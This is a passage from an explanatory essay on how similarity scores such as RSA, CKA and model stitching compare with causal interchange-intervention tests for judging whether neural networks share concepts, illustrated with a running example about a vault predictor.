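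Yamins and Nayebi (2026) give a more ambitious reply in *Contravariance Theory*. Cao and Yamins had argued informally in 2024 that, for a network of a given size, a harder task has fewer solutions, so any two of its solutions are more alike. Yamins and Nayebi turn this argument into theorems. They count a ReLU unit as *used* if the task has inputs on both sides of the unit's threshold and the next layer reads the unit's output. A task's hardness for a given layer is the smallest number of used units that layer can have in a network that solves the task.

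Suppose an injective linear map, plus a constant, carries one network's states onto another's at two adjacent layers, measured before the nonlinear step. Yamins and Nayebi prove that every used unit in the first network's earlier layer then has a counterpart in the second network, with the same values up to scale. A ReLU unit's output bends at the threshold, and a linear map of this kind can't remove the bend, so the two networks must bend in the same places.

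Yamins and Nayebi's second main result assumes agreement at the last layer only. If the earlier layers contain no redundant units, then their units must also match, layer by layer back towards the input, except for a set of weights with zero volume. They also prove approximate versions, in which a small mismatch at the last layer allows a bounded number of mismatched units in earlier layers.

Even these theorems don't guarantee high scores on RSA or CKA. Two networks can have the same used units but different numbers of copies of each, which is enough to make their similarity matrices differ. Yamins and Nayebi propose removing the redundant part of each matrix and comparing the core that remains.

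Theiss and colleagues object that people build larger networks for harder tasks, so the range of solutions need not narrow as tasks get harder. This is a fair objection to the informal principle, but it has less force against the theorems, which already assume few or no redundant units. The two groups disagree mostly about how much of a real network's width its task requires, which is an empirical question. Yamins and Nayebi think the share is often moderate or high, because language models keep improving as they grow, which suggests that the added capacity is useful. But a larger model could improve even if half of its new units duplicated the other half. Yamins and Nayebi don't measure the share, but they suggest estimating it by pruning units or retraining narrower networks.

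### What holds for large trained models

Large models demonstrably have some of this freedom. Language models are mostly *transformers*, in which each word position has a *query* vector and a *key* vector. The dot product of one position's query with another's key determines how much information passes between them. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) point out in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that we can multiply all the queries by an invertible matrix and all the keys by the transpose of its inverse without changing any of these dot products. This is the Q-transformation again. The angle between two queries therefore depends on the choice of weights and can differ between models that behave identically. RoPE, a common way of encoding word positions, restricts which matrices we can use, but the conclusion still holds.

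The same change does not affect the *residual stream*, the running vector to which each layer adds its result, so it is no reason to distrust angles measured there. Yamins and Nayebi find that linear agreement between two transformers can also propagate back through the residual stream, though its individual coordinates need not match. They expect units to match inside the blocks that read from the stream.

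It is much less clear that large models meet the conditions for a unique geometry. Braun and colleagues note that when a network has many spare parameters, gradient descent tends to favour solutions with small norms. They call this an inductive bias, not a general principle, and training may favour small weights without getting close to the minimum norm. Their theorems and those of Theiss and colleagues also cover only networks with one hidden layer. Yamins and Nayebi's theorems cover deep networks, but they do not show whether learned layers are free of redundant units or whether training steers weights towards the exceptional set. None of this work establishes that a large language model's function determines its similarity matrix.

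### Choosing the geometry

Another response is to choose the geometry instead of reading it off the weights. At its final layer, a language model turns the text so far into a context vector λ, and every token *y* (a word or part of a word) has an output vector γ(*y*). The probability that *y* comes next is proportional to exp(λ·γ(*y*)). *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the choices of vectors that leave these probabilities unchanged. We can replace every γ(*y*) by Q(γ(*y*) − γ₀), for any invertible matrix Q and fixed vector γ₀, if we also replace λ by Q⁻ᵀλ, where Q⁻ᵀ is the transpose of Q's inverse. The dot product becomes λ·γ(*y*) − λ·γ₀, and the second term cancels in the probabilities because it is the same for every token. The model's predictions therefore don't determine the angle between, say, the direction from male to female words and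 the direction from English to French ones.

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, fix such angles by what the concepts mean. Two concepts are *causally separable* if each can vary while the other stays put. From "king" we can change the sex to get "queen", the language to get "roi", or both to get "reine". A *causal inner product* is a way of measuring angles that makes the directions of causally separable concepts orthogonal. The version that Park and colleagues use in practice is

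⟨**a**, **b**⟩ = **a**ᵀΣ⁻¹**b**,

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the output vectors over the whole vocabulary. If we multiply every output vector by Q, then Σ becomes QΣQᵀ, and the product becomes

(Q**a**)ᵀ(QΣQᵀ)⁻¹(Q**b**) = **a**ᵀΣ⁻¹**b**,

as before. Applying the same recipe to the hidden states in the vault divides each coordinate by its spread over the four situations. The rectangle of A′ becomes a square and matches A's perfectly, as it should. B's hidden states also form a square, though, so B still matches A.

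The causal inner product also connects reading a concept with changing it. Yao and colleagues stress that the two involve different kinds of object. Under a Q-transformation, the difference **v** between two states becomes Q**v**, while the weights **w** of a linear probe become Q⁻ᵀ**w**, so we can't use one directly as the other. Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ converts the direction from "king" to "queen" among the output vectors into a direction that we can add to the context vector λ. If sex and language are orthogonal under the causal inner product, adding this direction raises the probability of "queen" relative to "king" without changing the odds of "roi" against "king".

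Orthogonality in real models gives less certain support for this choice. Park and colleagues tested the choice on LLaMA-2, an openly available language model. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that unrelated concepts in that model are almost orthogonal under the ordinary dot product too, even though training doesn't determine that product. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a critique of this line of work, reports that the orthogonality appears practically everywhere, including where it shouldn't. High dimension alone would produce much of it. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, the cosine of the angle between two random directions is typically within about 1/64 of zero, so near-orthogonality is weak evidence that an inner product reflects the independence of two concepts.

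The method also needs concepts that affect which word the model outputs. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) points out that the method was limited to two-valued concepts that a pair of single tokens can express, and that truthfulness has no such pair. Park et al., in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, extend it to categories such as "animal", but these too describe what the output is about. In the vault, B's output never varies with *d*, so no pair of outputs can be used to construct a direction for the diamond.

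## What similarity scores detect in trained networks

Braun and colleagues had to search for weights that make a network's hidden states form an elephant. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann studied the hidden states that ordinary training produces in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024). They trained networks to report several facts about each input, each through a separate output, and measured how strongly the hidden states reflected each fact.

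### A strong feature and a weak one

Their simplest network has 32 binary inputs and two outputs. One output is an *easy* feature, the value of a single input. The other is a *hard* feature, whether the sum of four other inputs is odd. The remaining 27 inputs are noise. After training, the network computes both features correctly on inputs outside its training set. It computes each output as a weighted sum of the activations in its last hidden layer.

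Lampinen and colleagues measured a feature's strength by predicting the activations of that layer from the feature's value alone and calculating the share of the total variance that the prediction explained. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a later perspective on these experiments, reports that the easy feature explained over 50 per cent of the variance and the hard feature around 5 per cent.

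The weak feature still controls its own output. Lampinen and colleagues predicted the hidden states with a feature present and with it absent, then added or subtracted multiples of the difference. Moving along the easy feature's direction could flip the easy answer on every test input without changing any hard answer. Moving along the hard feature's direction could likewise flip the hard answers without changing the easy ones, though a very large push also disturbed the easy answers. Flipping the hard answers took a smaller push than flipping the easy ones. A comparison by causal role would therefore count the two features equally.

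A similarity score does not count them equally, because each feature contributes to the similarity matrix in proportion to its variance. Suppose a network's hidden states contained only these two features, uncorrelated and with variances in the ratio 10 to 1. Its linear CKA with a network that carries only the easy feature would be

10/√(10² + 1²) ≈ 0.995,

and with a network that carries only the hard feature it would be 1/√101 ≈ 0.10. Real hidden states contain other variance too, but RSA on trained networks gives the same picture. The 2025 perspective reports that networks trained on both tasks look very similar to networks trained on the easy task alone and very different from networks trained on the hard task alone. Anyone who used the score to find networks that share the hard concept would reject networks that compute it perfectly.

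The same weighting affects methods for finding concepts inside a single network. *Principal component analysis* finds the directions along which the hidden states vary most. When Lampinen and colleagues kept only the top two directions, the network's accuracy was still perfect on the easy feature but at chance on the hard one, and it stayed at chance until they kept at least four. They expect a similar bias in *sparse autoencoders*, which break a model's activations into more interpretable features. Sparse autoencoders are trained to reconstruct the activations, and the reconstruction error depends most on features with high variance.

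The easy feature in the vault is probably what the camera shows, and the hard one is whether the diamond is still there when the footage is fake. A predictor and its owner could then get a high similarity score mainly because both represent the footage. The score would reflect a real similarity, but the owner would learn little from it about whether the predictor also represents the diamond's presence.

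### Why the hard feature is weak

The order of learning partly explains why the easy feature dominates. It is available almost from the start, since a linear readout can recover it from an untrained network with at least 98 per cent accuracy. Its variance also keeps growing long after the network has learned it, especially while performance on the hard feature is improving fastest. When Lampinen and colleagues trained the hard feature first, the gap between the two narrowed, but the easy feature still dominated.

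The rest of the explanation is that networks can compute the same nonlinear feature in ways that produce different hidden states, as the two families of XOR solutions showed. If the XOR inputs *x* and *y* are now 0 or 1, one network could compute "*x* or *y*" and "*x* and *y*" and subtract the second from the first. Another could compute "*x* without *y*" and "*y* without *x*" and add them. The table compares their hidden states with those of a third network that only copies its inputs.

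| Inputs (*x*, *y*) | Subtracting network | Adding network | Copying network |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (0, 0) | (1, 1) |

The subtracting network produces the same hidden state for (0, 1) and (1, 0), and the adding network does so for (0, 0) and (1, 1), so no function of one network's hidden states can reproduce the other's. XOR explains only a third of the variance in each network's hidden states. The linear CKA between the two XOR networks is 0.2, but each has a CKA of 0.63 with the copying network, even though no linear readout can recover XOR from the copying network's hidden states.

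Trained networks show the same reversal. In their perspective article, Lampinen and colleagues trained five networks on each combination of tasks. Networks trained on several hard tasks looked more like networks trained on easier tasks with the same inputs than like other networks trained on the same hard tasks.

Lampinen and colleagues tested how much the different routes contribute to the gap in variance. They gave each pattern of the relevant inputs its own label and measured how much variance all the labels explained together. With this measure, anything the network computes from those inputs alone, by any route, counts toward the hard feature. A large gap remained when the network had learned both features at once, but the gap vanished when it had learned the hard feature first. Learning order and the variety of routes therefore seem to jointly account for the gap.

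A low score between two networks is therefore weak evidence that they lack a common concept, though it can still reflect a real difference. For example, the adding and subtracting networks both compute XOR but use different intermediate concepts, and a causal analysis of their hidden units would also reveal that difference.

The bias towards easy features isn't universal. In one experiment, image networks with *residual connections*, which carry a layer's input past it unchanged, represented shape more strongly than colour, although they learned colour first. Adam, a common training algorithm, slightly favoured the hard feature when combined with moderate *dropout*, which randomly silences units during training. Factors unrelated to difficulty also matter. Features present in 10 per cent of the training data explained less variance than equally difficult features present in half of it, and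 transformers represented the features they had to output first more strongly than those they output later. So we can't correct a score by assuming that the more weakly represented feature is always the harder one.

Lampinen and colleagues end their case against inferring computation from representations with an extreme example, *homomorphic encryption*, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it. Each step produces an encrypted state that decrypts to the result the same step would have given on the original data. The distances between encrypted states need not resemble the distances between the values they stand for, since the scheme is designed to hide those values. Yet each value still has its usual causes and effects. The example shows that a system can use a concept systematically without representing it in any recognisable geometry. It doesn't suggest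 that trained networks do so, and the slowness of such computation may be one reason they would not.

### Different features with the same distances

Scores can also be too high, because features that differ in the world may vary together in the test inputs. The two trimmed networks, one carrying only *d* and the other only *c*, have a linear CKA of 0 over the four situations in the vault. If the owner tests them only on days when the camera is accurate, *d* equals *c* every time, so the two networks have identical hidden states and their CKA is 1.

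In *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis* (2022), Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues built cases like this with images. They use *mimic effect* for a high score between systems that rely on different features, and *modulation effect* for a change in the score when the test inputs change. The rise from 0 to 1 in the vault example involves both.

An image network that had already learned from a large collection of photographs was trained further on 50,000 small pictures in ten categories. Other networks learned from copies of these pictures in which the position of a single pixel revealed the category. Every picture of a ship had the pixel in one place, for example, and every picture of a dog had it in another. In one version, a search algorithm chose the ten positions so that the distances between them matched the distances between categories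 in the first network, with a rank correlation above 0.9. In two other versions, the distances between positions were uncorrelated or negatively correlated with those in the first network.

The first network ignored the pixel and classified the pictures equally well with or without it. The other three classified perfectly when the pixel was present and close to chance when it was missing, so they relied on quite different features from the first. On test pictures with the pixel, however, the RSA score between the first network and the one with matching positions was close to the score between two normally trained networks. The networks with uncorrelated or negatively correlated positions had much lower scores. On pictures without the pixel, all three had low RSA scores with the first network.

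Dujmović and colleagues then replaced the first network with recordings from the inferior temporal cortex, an area involved in recognising objects, of macaques viewing 3,200 images in eight categories. This time a white patch of five by five pixels indicated the category. When the patch's positions were matched to the recordings, networks that relied entirely on the patch were as similar to the macaque brain by RSA as networks trained on natural images.

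A fourth simulation weakens the objection that such a close match has to be arranged and might never arise from natural confounds. It used human brain data and 910 images in six categories, 818 for training and 92 for testing. Dujmović and colleagues placed the pixels by hand, following only the hierarchy of categories and not consulting the brain data. Pixels for animate things were closer to one another than to pixels for inanimate things, and pixels for faces were closer to one another than to pixels for bodies. These positions gave a score equal to that of a normally trained network, while random positions gave a significantly lower score. Textures and colours plausibly follow the same hierarchy, since a dog is more like a cat than a ship in many ways.

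Dujmović and colleagues acknowledge that their simulations don't show that a confound of this kind produced any published match between networks and brains. The agreement in their simulations is still real. On pictures with the pixel, both kinds of network represent the category, and represent similar categories as similar. They differ in whether the picture or the pixel determines that representation, which is part of its causal role. A high score is evidence that two systems distinguish these inputs in similar ways. To conclude that they share a concept of a ship, we also have to separately vary the ship and whatever tends to accompany it.

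Someone who agrees with Churchland that meaning lies in the relations among representations could conclude from the match that the two networks share meanings. Dujmović and colleagues reply that these relations change with the test set, so the networks would share meanings on some pictures but not on others. A defender of Churchland's view could respond that only distances over all possible inputs matter, but no experiment measures those.

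### How the units divide the work

The scores can miss another difference, which Bertram and colleagues studied in an experiment with digits. They trained one three-layer image network normally and another with an added penalty that pulled units preferring the same digit towards the same pattern of responses. Both networks got about 98.5 per cent of digits right, but units in the second became specialists for particular digits.

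Bertram and colleagues then compared 20 normal and 20 specialist networks with normally trained ones. The normal and specialist networks scored 0.958 and 0.961 on RSA, 0.976 each on CKA, and 0.950 and 0.941 on a measure based on Procrustes alignment. None of these differences was statistically significant. The researchers also tried a measure that represents each unit, rather than each input, as a point based on its responses to the inputs, and compares the shapes of the two clouds of units. This score was 0.958 for the normal networks and 0.502 for the specialists. The specialist networks' digits also shared fewer influential units, according to a measure that estimates each unit's contribution to an answer.

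A stronger penalty did lower the RSA score, to 0.897 in a single comparison, so the scores are at least somewhat sensitive to how the units divide the work. It is less clear whether the specialisation affected behaviour. On heavily blurred digits the normal networks averaged 31.8 per cent and the specialised networks 28.2, but the difference was not significant at any single level of blur from moderate to heavy. The penalty also sharpened the units' responses, so it did more than rearrange them.

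Bertram and colleagues do not claim that their own measure identifies causal circuits, and using it that way would be risky because it depends on individual units. Rotating the hidden states generally changes the measure's value but need not change any variable's causal role. Their result is a reason to doubt that a high RSA score means two networks use the same circuits, but not a reason to think that the specialist and normal networks have different concepts of a seven.

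### Families and convergence

In *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems*, Wu, Saha and colleagues (2026) present evidence that similarity scores detect stable facts about trained models. They compared 35 vision models, all trained on the same collection of images, and grouped them into families by architecture and by whether training used human labels. For each similarity measure, they subtracted the average similarity between families from the average similarity within families and divided the difference by the typical spread of the scores. The result, *d′*, is higher when a measure separates the families better.

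| Measure | *d′* |
|---|---|
| RSA | 3.95 |
| Linear CKA | 3.91 |
| Soft matching (pairs up individual units) | 3.59 |
| Procrustes alignment | 2.96 |
| Linear regression | 2.09 |
| Two variants of CCA | 1.55 and 1.02 |

Measures that allow any linear map between networks did worst. Wu and colleagues ranked the measures in much the same order using brain scans of four people who had looked at the same 1,000 images. They tested whether each measure could match the same visual region across people and separate it from other regions. When they combined all the measures into one network of similarities, *d′* for the vision models rose to 12.42, and models trained without labels formed a single group regardless of their architecture.

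The differences that RSA and CKA register therefore reliably reflect how a model was built and trained. But this test groups models into families by origin, so the result has no simple bearing on shared concepts. Two models from different families may both recognise dogs, and a measure that separates them very well may be responding to differences that do not prevent them from sharing the concept of a dog. Linear regression separates families less well, possibly because the information a linear readout can recover is more widely shared. Wu and colleagues leave open whether this weaker separation reflects convergent solutions, task constraints or a weakness of the measure.

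Independently trained systems resemble one another to some degree, as Laakso and Cottrell's colour networks did. Attempts to match vision models to language models without paired examples have also partly succeeded. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the *Platonic representation hypothesis*, which holds that models with different data and tasks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. If that is right, human concepts might have recognisable counterparts in any sufficiently capable network.

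In their perspective, Lampinen and colleagues offer two explanations for the resemblance. The optimistic one is that real constraints limit how a learning system can represent the world, such as which solutions it can compute efficiently or reach through training. The other is that all the systems learn the easiest features, and these dominate every score. Both can be partly true, and a high overall score is consistent with either. A more telling comparison would first remove what the easy features explain in both systems, then measure the remaining agreement.

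Researchers who compare models with brains often treat the agreement between two people's brains as the highest score a model can be expected to reach, and attribute the rest to noise. If people compute some hard features in different ways, some of what is treated as noise is computation. A model could then reach that score without computing those features at all, just as the networks trained on easy tasks matched the hard-task networks better than the hard-task networks matched one another. Lampinen and colleagues cite a study of language comprehension in which different people shared a few dimensions, but most of the explainable variance within each person lay outside those dimensions.

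### When similarity affects behaviour

For some concepts, similarity is part of how the system uses them. When people learn that birds have a certain hormone, they infer slightly more readily that robins have it than that penguins do, although they know both are birds. The psychologist Steven Sloman reported this pattern in 1998 and concluded that people may judge such cases by how similar the two categories are, such as penguins and birds, without consulting a stored classification.

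Rodriguez, Mueller and Misra (2024), in *Characterizing the Role of Similarity in the Property Inferences of Language Models*, put questions of this kind to four language models. They invented the properties so that the models could not rely on known facts. For example, they asked whether robins are "daxable", given that birds are. Half of their 4,032 pairs consisted of a category and one of its members. In the other half, neither item was a member of the other, and these pairs were split equally between similar and dissimilar. They measured similarity using either people's judgements of which of three things is the odd one out or another language model's vectors. By the human-derived measure, a bee is closer to the category of birds (0.92) than a penguin is (0.82).

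Classification strongly influenced the models' answers, which matched its predictions 79 to 85 per cent of the time on the pairs chosen with the human-derived measure. But the models were also more likely to answer yes as similarity rose, with rank correlations of 0.59 to 0.68 for the human-derived measure and 0.26 to 0.42 for the other measure. According to Rodriguez and colleagues, similarity accounts for many of the models' mistakes, both wrong yes answers and wrong no answers. They then intervened on the models' activations to find the part responsible for the answers, and report that it reflects both classification and similarity.

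The similarities came from outside the models, so the correlations alone don't show that distances between the models' own hidden states produce the answers. But the correlations and interventions together make it hard to treat similarity as a by-product here. If two systems extend new properties from one animal to another in the same graded way, that is evidence they share the concept of a bird in a sense that matters for behaviour. Comparing the systems only on a yes-or-no variable, "is a bird", would miss this evidence.

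The strength of a feature can also affect what a network learns next. Lampinen and colleagues took networks that had learned an easy and a hard feature well, and trained new classifiers on their hidden states to predict a label that depended equally on both features. The classifiers relied on both about equally when each feature predicted the label only weakly, but when both were highly predictive, test data in which the two features disagreed showed that the classifiers relied more on the easy one.

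A belief probe is a classifier of this kind. If the vault's owner trains one only on days when the camera correctly shows whether the diamond is there, the probe will probably track either the camera image or the diamond, whichever the network represents more strongly, even if the network represents both perfectly.

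## How causal role is tested by swapping internal states

Even if a probe tracks the diamond and not the camera image, it doesn't show whether or how the network uses that information. To find out, researchers have to intervene on the network, and they need a prediction of how its output should change, which a causal model provides.

### Causal models and causal abstraction

A *causal model* is a set of variables, each with a range of possible values and a mechanism that computes its value from the values of other variables. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) gives the example of a circuit with four binary inputs. An intermediate variable B₁ is 1 if the first two inputs are equal and 0 otherwise, and B₂ does the same for the last two. The output is 1 if B₁ and B₂ are equal. To intervene on a variable, we replace its mechanism with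 a constant. If we hold B₂ at 1, the last two inputs no longer affect the output, which is 1 exactly when the first two inputs are equal.

A neural network is also a causal model, with a variable for every activation. To test whether it works like the circuit, we need an *alignment*, which assigns a group of activations to each variable of the circuit and gives a rule for translating the group's values into the variable's value. In the network that accompanies the circuit example, one ReLU unit receives *x*₁ − *x*₂ and another receives *x*₂ − *x*₁. Both activations are 0 if the two inputs are equal, and exactly one is positive if they differ. The alignment assigns this pair of units to B₁ and translates their values to 1 when the two activations are equal.

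The circuit is a *causal abstraction* of the network if we get the same result whether we intervene on the network and then translate, or translate first and then intervene on the circuit. Let N(**x**; *i*) be the state of the network when it processes input **x** under intervention *i*, let M be the simple model, and let τ be the translation. Then the condition is

τ(N(**x**; *i*)) = M(τ(**x**); τ(*i*))

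for every input and every intervention that the translation covers.

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) shows that any alignment combines three steps: ignoring some of the network's variables, merging others into groups, and merging values that the simple model treats alike. The last step affects which concept we attribute to a system. The paper borrows an example from the philosopher Stephen Yablo, in which a bird has learned to peck at anything red. If we say that it pecks at a target because the target is crimson, we wrongly suggest that it would ignore a scarlet one. A model that merges all the reds into one value makes the right prediction. If we had tested the bird only with crimson and green targets, both the crimson model and the red model would have fitted its behavior.

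### A swap in the vault

In the simplest causal model for the vault, a variable D represents whether the diamond is there and determines the answer. To test this model on a network, researchers must set the matching activation to a value that means "in the vault", but in a real network nobody knows that value in advance. They usually get it through an *interchange intervention*, which copies the activation produced by a *source* input into a run on a *base* input.

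In the base situation, the diamond is gone but the camera still shows one, (0, 1). In the source situation, the diamond is in place and the camera shows it, (1, 1).

| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden state on the base | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Output on the base | 0 | 1 |
| Hidden state after swapping the first coordinate | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Output after the swap | 1 | 1 |

The causal model predicts an answer of 1 after the swap. Both networks output 1, but only A's output changed. If we exchange the roles of base and source, the model predicts 0. A then outputs 0 and B still outputs 1.

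One successful swap is therefore weak evidence, and researchers report the share of swaps that succeed. This is the *interchange intervention accuracy* (IIA). For a single variable and *n* inputs,

IIA = (number of base–source pairs for which the network's output after the swap matches the causal model's) / *n*².

The four situations give 16 base-source pairs. Network A matches the prediction on all of them, so its IIA is 1. Network B outputs whatever the base's camera shows, which agrees with the source's diamond in 8 of the 16, so its IIA is 0.5.

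The test also separates A from B even if the owner can test only on days when the camera is accurate. On those days the networks also give the same outputs, so neither similarity scores nor behaviour can distinguish them. But swapping the first coordinate between (1, 1) and (0, 0) produces the states (0, 1) and (1, 0), to which A and B respond differently. A succeeds on all four pairs and B on two. The swap breaks the correlation between the two coordinates by creating states that the test inputs never produced, which carries its own risks.

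### Finding the direction to swap

These swaps worked because one coordinate encoded *d* alone. In the copy of A rotated by 45 degrees, each unit carries a mixture of *d* and *c*. The base state becomes (−1/√2, 1/√2) and the source state (0, √2). Swapping the first unit gives (0, 1/√2), and undoing the rotation turns this into *d* = 0.5 and *c* = 0.5, which matches no situation in the vault. If we undo the rotation before the swap, we can exchange *d* alone and get (1, 1). We then reapply the rotation and return the state to the network, which outputs 1, as the causal model predicts.

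A researcher who had tried only the raw units would have concluded that the causal model was wrong. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* gives a similar example with a 20-degree rotation and introduces a method for finding the right rotation, *distributed alignment search*. The method looks for an orthogonal matrix Q, which rotates or reflects the hidden states so that the hypothesised variable occupies certain coordinates. Let S be the diagonal matrix with a 1 for each of those coordinates and a 0 for the rest. The state after the swap is

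**h**(new) = Q⁻¹[(I − S)Q**h**(base) + SQ**h**(source)].

In words, the researcher rotates both states, copies the chosen coordinates from the source to the base, and rotates the result back.

Gradient descent finds Q. For each pair of a base and a source, the causal model determines the answer the network should give after the swap, and the loss is the cross-entropy between the network's output and that answer. The network's weights stay frozen, so the search can change only which part of the state the researcher swaps.

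We can work out the loss in the vault if we use squared error instead. Suppose the researcher swaps the component of A's state along a direction at an angle θ to the *d* axis. Let Δ*d* and Δ*c* be the differences between source and base. After the swap, A outputs

*d* + Δ*d* cos²θ + Δ*c* sin θ cos θ,

where *d* is the base's value, and the causal model predicts *d* + Δ*d*. The average squared gap over the 16 pairs is ½ sin²θ. It is ½ for the direction that carries *c*, ¼ for the raw units of the rotated copy, and 0 for the direction that carries *d*. From any starting angle other than exactly 90 degrees, gradient descent leads to the correct direction.

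In a real network, the researcher also has to decide how many coordinates to swap. The original method requires a separate search for this number. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) describes a version that learns the boundaries between variables along with the rotation, and applies it to Alpaca, a language model.

### What a perfect score can reveal

The first test of distributed alignment search used *hierarchical equality*, a task that psychologists use to study reasoning about relations. The input is four objects, *w*, *x*, *y* and *z*. The answer is "true" if *w* = *x* and *y* = *z*, or if *w* ≠ *x* and *y* ≠ *z*. The circuit with B₁ and B₂ is a binary version of this task. In the experiment, each object was a random vector, and a network with three hidden layers learned to answer perfectly on vectors it had never seen.

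The researchers compared three causal models that all give the right answer to every input but compute different intermediate steps. This table gives the IIA for a network with 16 units in each layer when 8 coordinates are swapped for each variable. Guessing gives about 0.5.

| Intermediate variables | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether *w* = *x* and whether *y* = *z* | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
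| Whether *w* = *x* only | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Which object *w* is | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.51 |

In the first layer, the two equality relations thus have the same causal role as in the first model. The scores fall in later layers, presumably because the network has already combined the relations. Without the rotation, the researchers would have missed the two relations, since a search over groups of raw units reached only 0.60 for them in layer 1. The scores are the best of three runs and come from the data used to fit the rotation, so they may be somewhat too high.

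The researchers then applied a second rotation within the coordinates for *w* = *x* to search for a part that carried the identity of *w*. The IIA was about 0.5, so the network had kept the relation but not the identities of the objects, at least in those coordinates.

A second experiment gave a different result. The researchers fine-tuned BERT, a 12-layer language model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The two sentences differed in a single word, such as "taxi" and "car". The causal model had one variable for whether the first word entails the second and another for whether the sentences contain a negation, which reverses the answer. In layer 9 the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) was 1.00. But the coordinates for entailment could be split into one part for each word, with an IIA of 0.98. BERT had stored the two words separately, and its later layers computed the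 relation between them.

So a perfect IIA is compatible with quite different internal states. Swapping the pair of words has the same effect as swapping the relation, because the later layers compute the relation from whatever pair they receive. If the vault's predictor had a variable with a perfect IIA for "the diamond is in the vault", that variable might likewise be a set of clues, such as an open door and a lighter pedestal, from which later layers infer that the diamond is gone. A researcher would need the second search to find out whether it was.

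According to *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), a score of 1 for every variable indicates that all the interventions tested have the same effect in the causal model as in the network, but several causal models may achieve these scores.

### Changes the test ignores

This table shows how four changes to network A affect the distances between its hidden states. It also shows how they affect the IIA for *d* when the researcher swaps the direction that carries *d*.

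| Change to network A | Distances | IIA for *d* |
|---|---|---|
| Rotate the hidden states, and the output weights with them | same | 1 |
| Triple *c* (network A′) | changed | 1 |
| Add a unit with twice the absolute difference of *d* and *c*, and give it an output weight of 0 | order reversed | 1 |
| Change the output weights from (1, 0) to (0, 1) (network B) | same | 0.5 |

The second and third changes don't affect the result of the causal test because they alter only activity that has no influence on the output. The fourth change does affect it because the test uses the output weights.

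But if the researcher allows only rotations and reflections, some changes that preserve the network's function can still affect the test's result. Suppose a network reports whether the diamond is in place (*d*) and whether the camera shows it (*c*), and its two hidden units carry *d* + *c* and *c*. Its state is (1, 1) when the diamond is gone but the camera shows one, and (1, 0) when the diamond is in place but the camera doesn't show it. Copying the first unit's value from the second situation into the first changes nothing, because the value is 1 in both, so the network still reports that the diamond is gone. No rotation or reflection fixes this, because changing *d* moves the state along the first axis, changing *c* moves it along the diagonal, and these directions are not perpendicular.

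When the researcher aligns networks using only rotations, two networks that behave identically can get different scores, because a Q-transformation can turn perpendicular directions into slanted ones without changing behaviour. Allowing any invertible linear map solves this problem. The researcher can then subtract the second unit from the first, swap the result, and add the second unit back. We could allow even more flexible maps, including nonlinear ones, but they also produce more false matches.

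IIA also depends on which layer is swapped, as it did in the equality networks, and on when the swap happens. A low score at one layer or moment may mean only that the network has not yet computed the variable or no longer uses it.

### Stitching one network to another

Researchers can also compare two networks without writing down a causal model. In *model stitching*, which Lenc and Vedaldi introduced in 2015, a researcher runs one network up to some layer, converts its hidden state with a small *stitching layer*, and passes the result to the later layers of another network. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) describes the usual procedure, in which the researcher freezes both networks and trains only the stitching layer, using either the correct labels or the second network's own outputs. The score is usually the accuracy of the combined network.

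The stitching layer must not do the task by itself. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) requires the layer to be flexible enough for non-trivial conversions without giving the combined network more capacity than its two halves. Many researchers therefore use linear maps. *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024) reports that networks trained on the same task under different settings can be stitched with minimal loss. This seems to suggest that successful networks arrive at functionally similar representations.

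The vault shows why we should be cautious about that conclusion. If we join the first half of A to the second half of B with a stitching layer that leaves the state unchanged, the combined network outputs *c*, exactly as B does, so the stitch is perfect. But it succeeds because B's second half reads *c*, which lies in A's behavioural null space, meaning that A carries this information but never uses it.

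Training the stitching layer to reproduce the second network's hidden states instead of its outputs would not prevent this. The hidden states of A and B are already identical, so the best conversion still leaves them unchanged.

A second weakness is that stitching replaces the whole state of the receiving network. The stitching layer therefore has to produce only one suitable state for each answer, without reproducing the normal variation in the receiving network's states. Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023), in *Model Stitching*, found that in small image networks they could stitch a late layer of one network to a much earlier layer of another and still get high accuracy. They suspect that the stitching layer produces representations that differ from those the receiving layer normally gets but happen to work. *Model Alignment Search* cites a 2025 result by Smith and colleagues that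 even networks trained on notably different tasks can be stitched together.

Even a faithful conversion of whole states wouldn't show that individual concepts match. Dhimoila, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity*, distinguish *translation*, which recovers one network's state from the other's, from *concept consistency*, in which the concepts correspond one to one. The sparse autoencoders they study describe a state as a sum of a few entries from a dictionary of concepts, which can include redundant entries. In the vault, one autoencoder might describe the state (1, 1) as "diamond" plus "camera" and another as a single entry for "both". Each description can be translated perfectly into the other, even though they use different concepts.

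Dhimoila and colleagues prove that translation and consistency coincide if each dictionary reconstructs states perfectly and no two descriptions give the same state. Their experiments used interventions to score each property separately, and training for one did not reliably produce the other. Human judges were more likely to recognise matching concepts in concept pairs with a high combined score than in low-scoring pairs (odds ratio 1.50). Having only 1 per cent of the data in pairs was enough to recover the correspondence between individual states.

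### Swapping part of a state between networks

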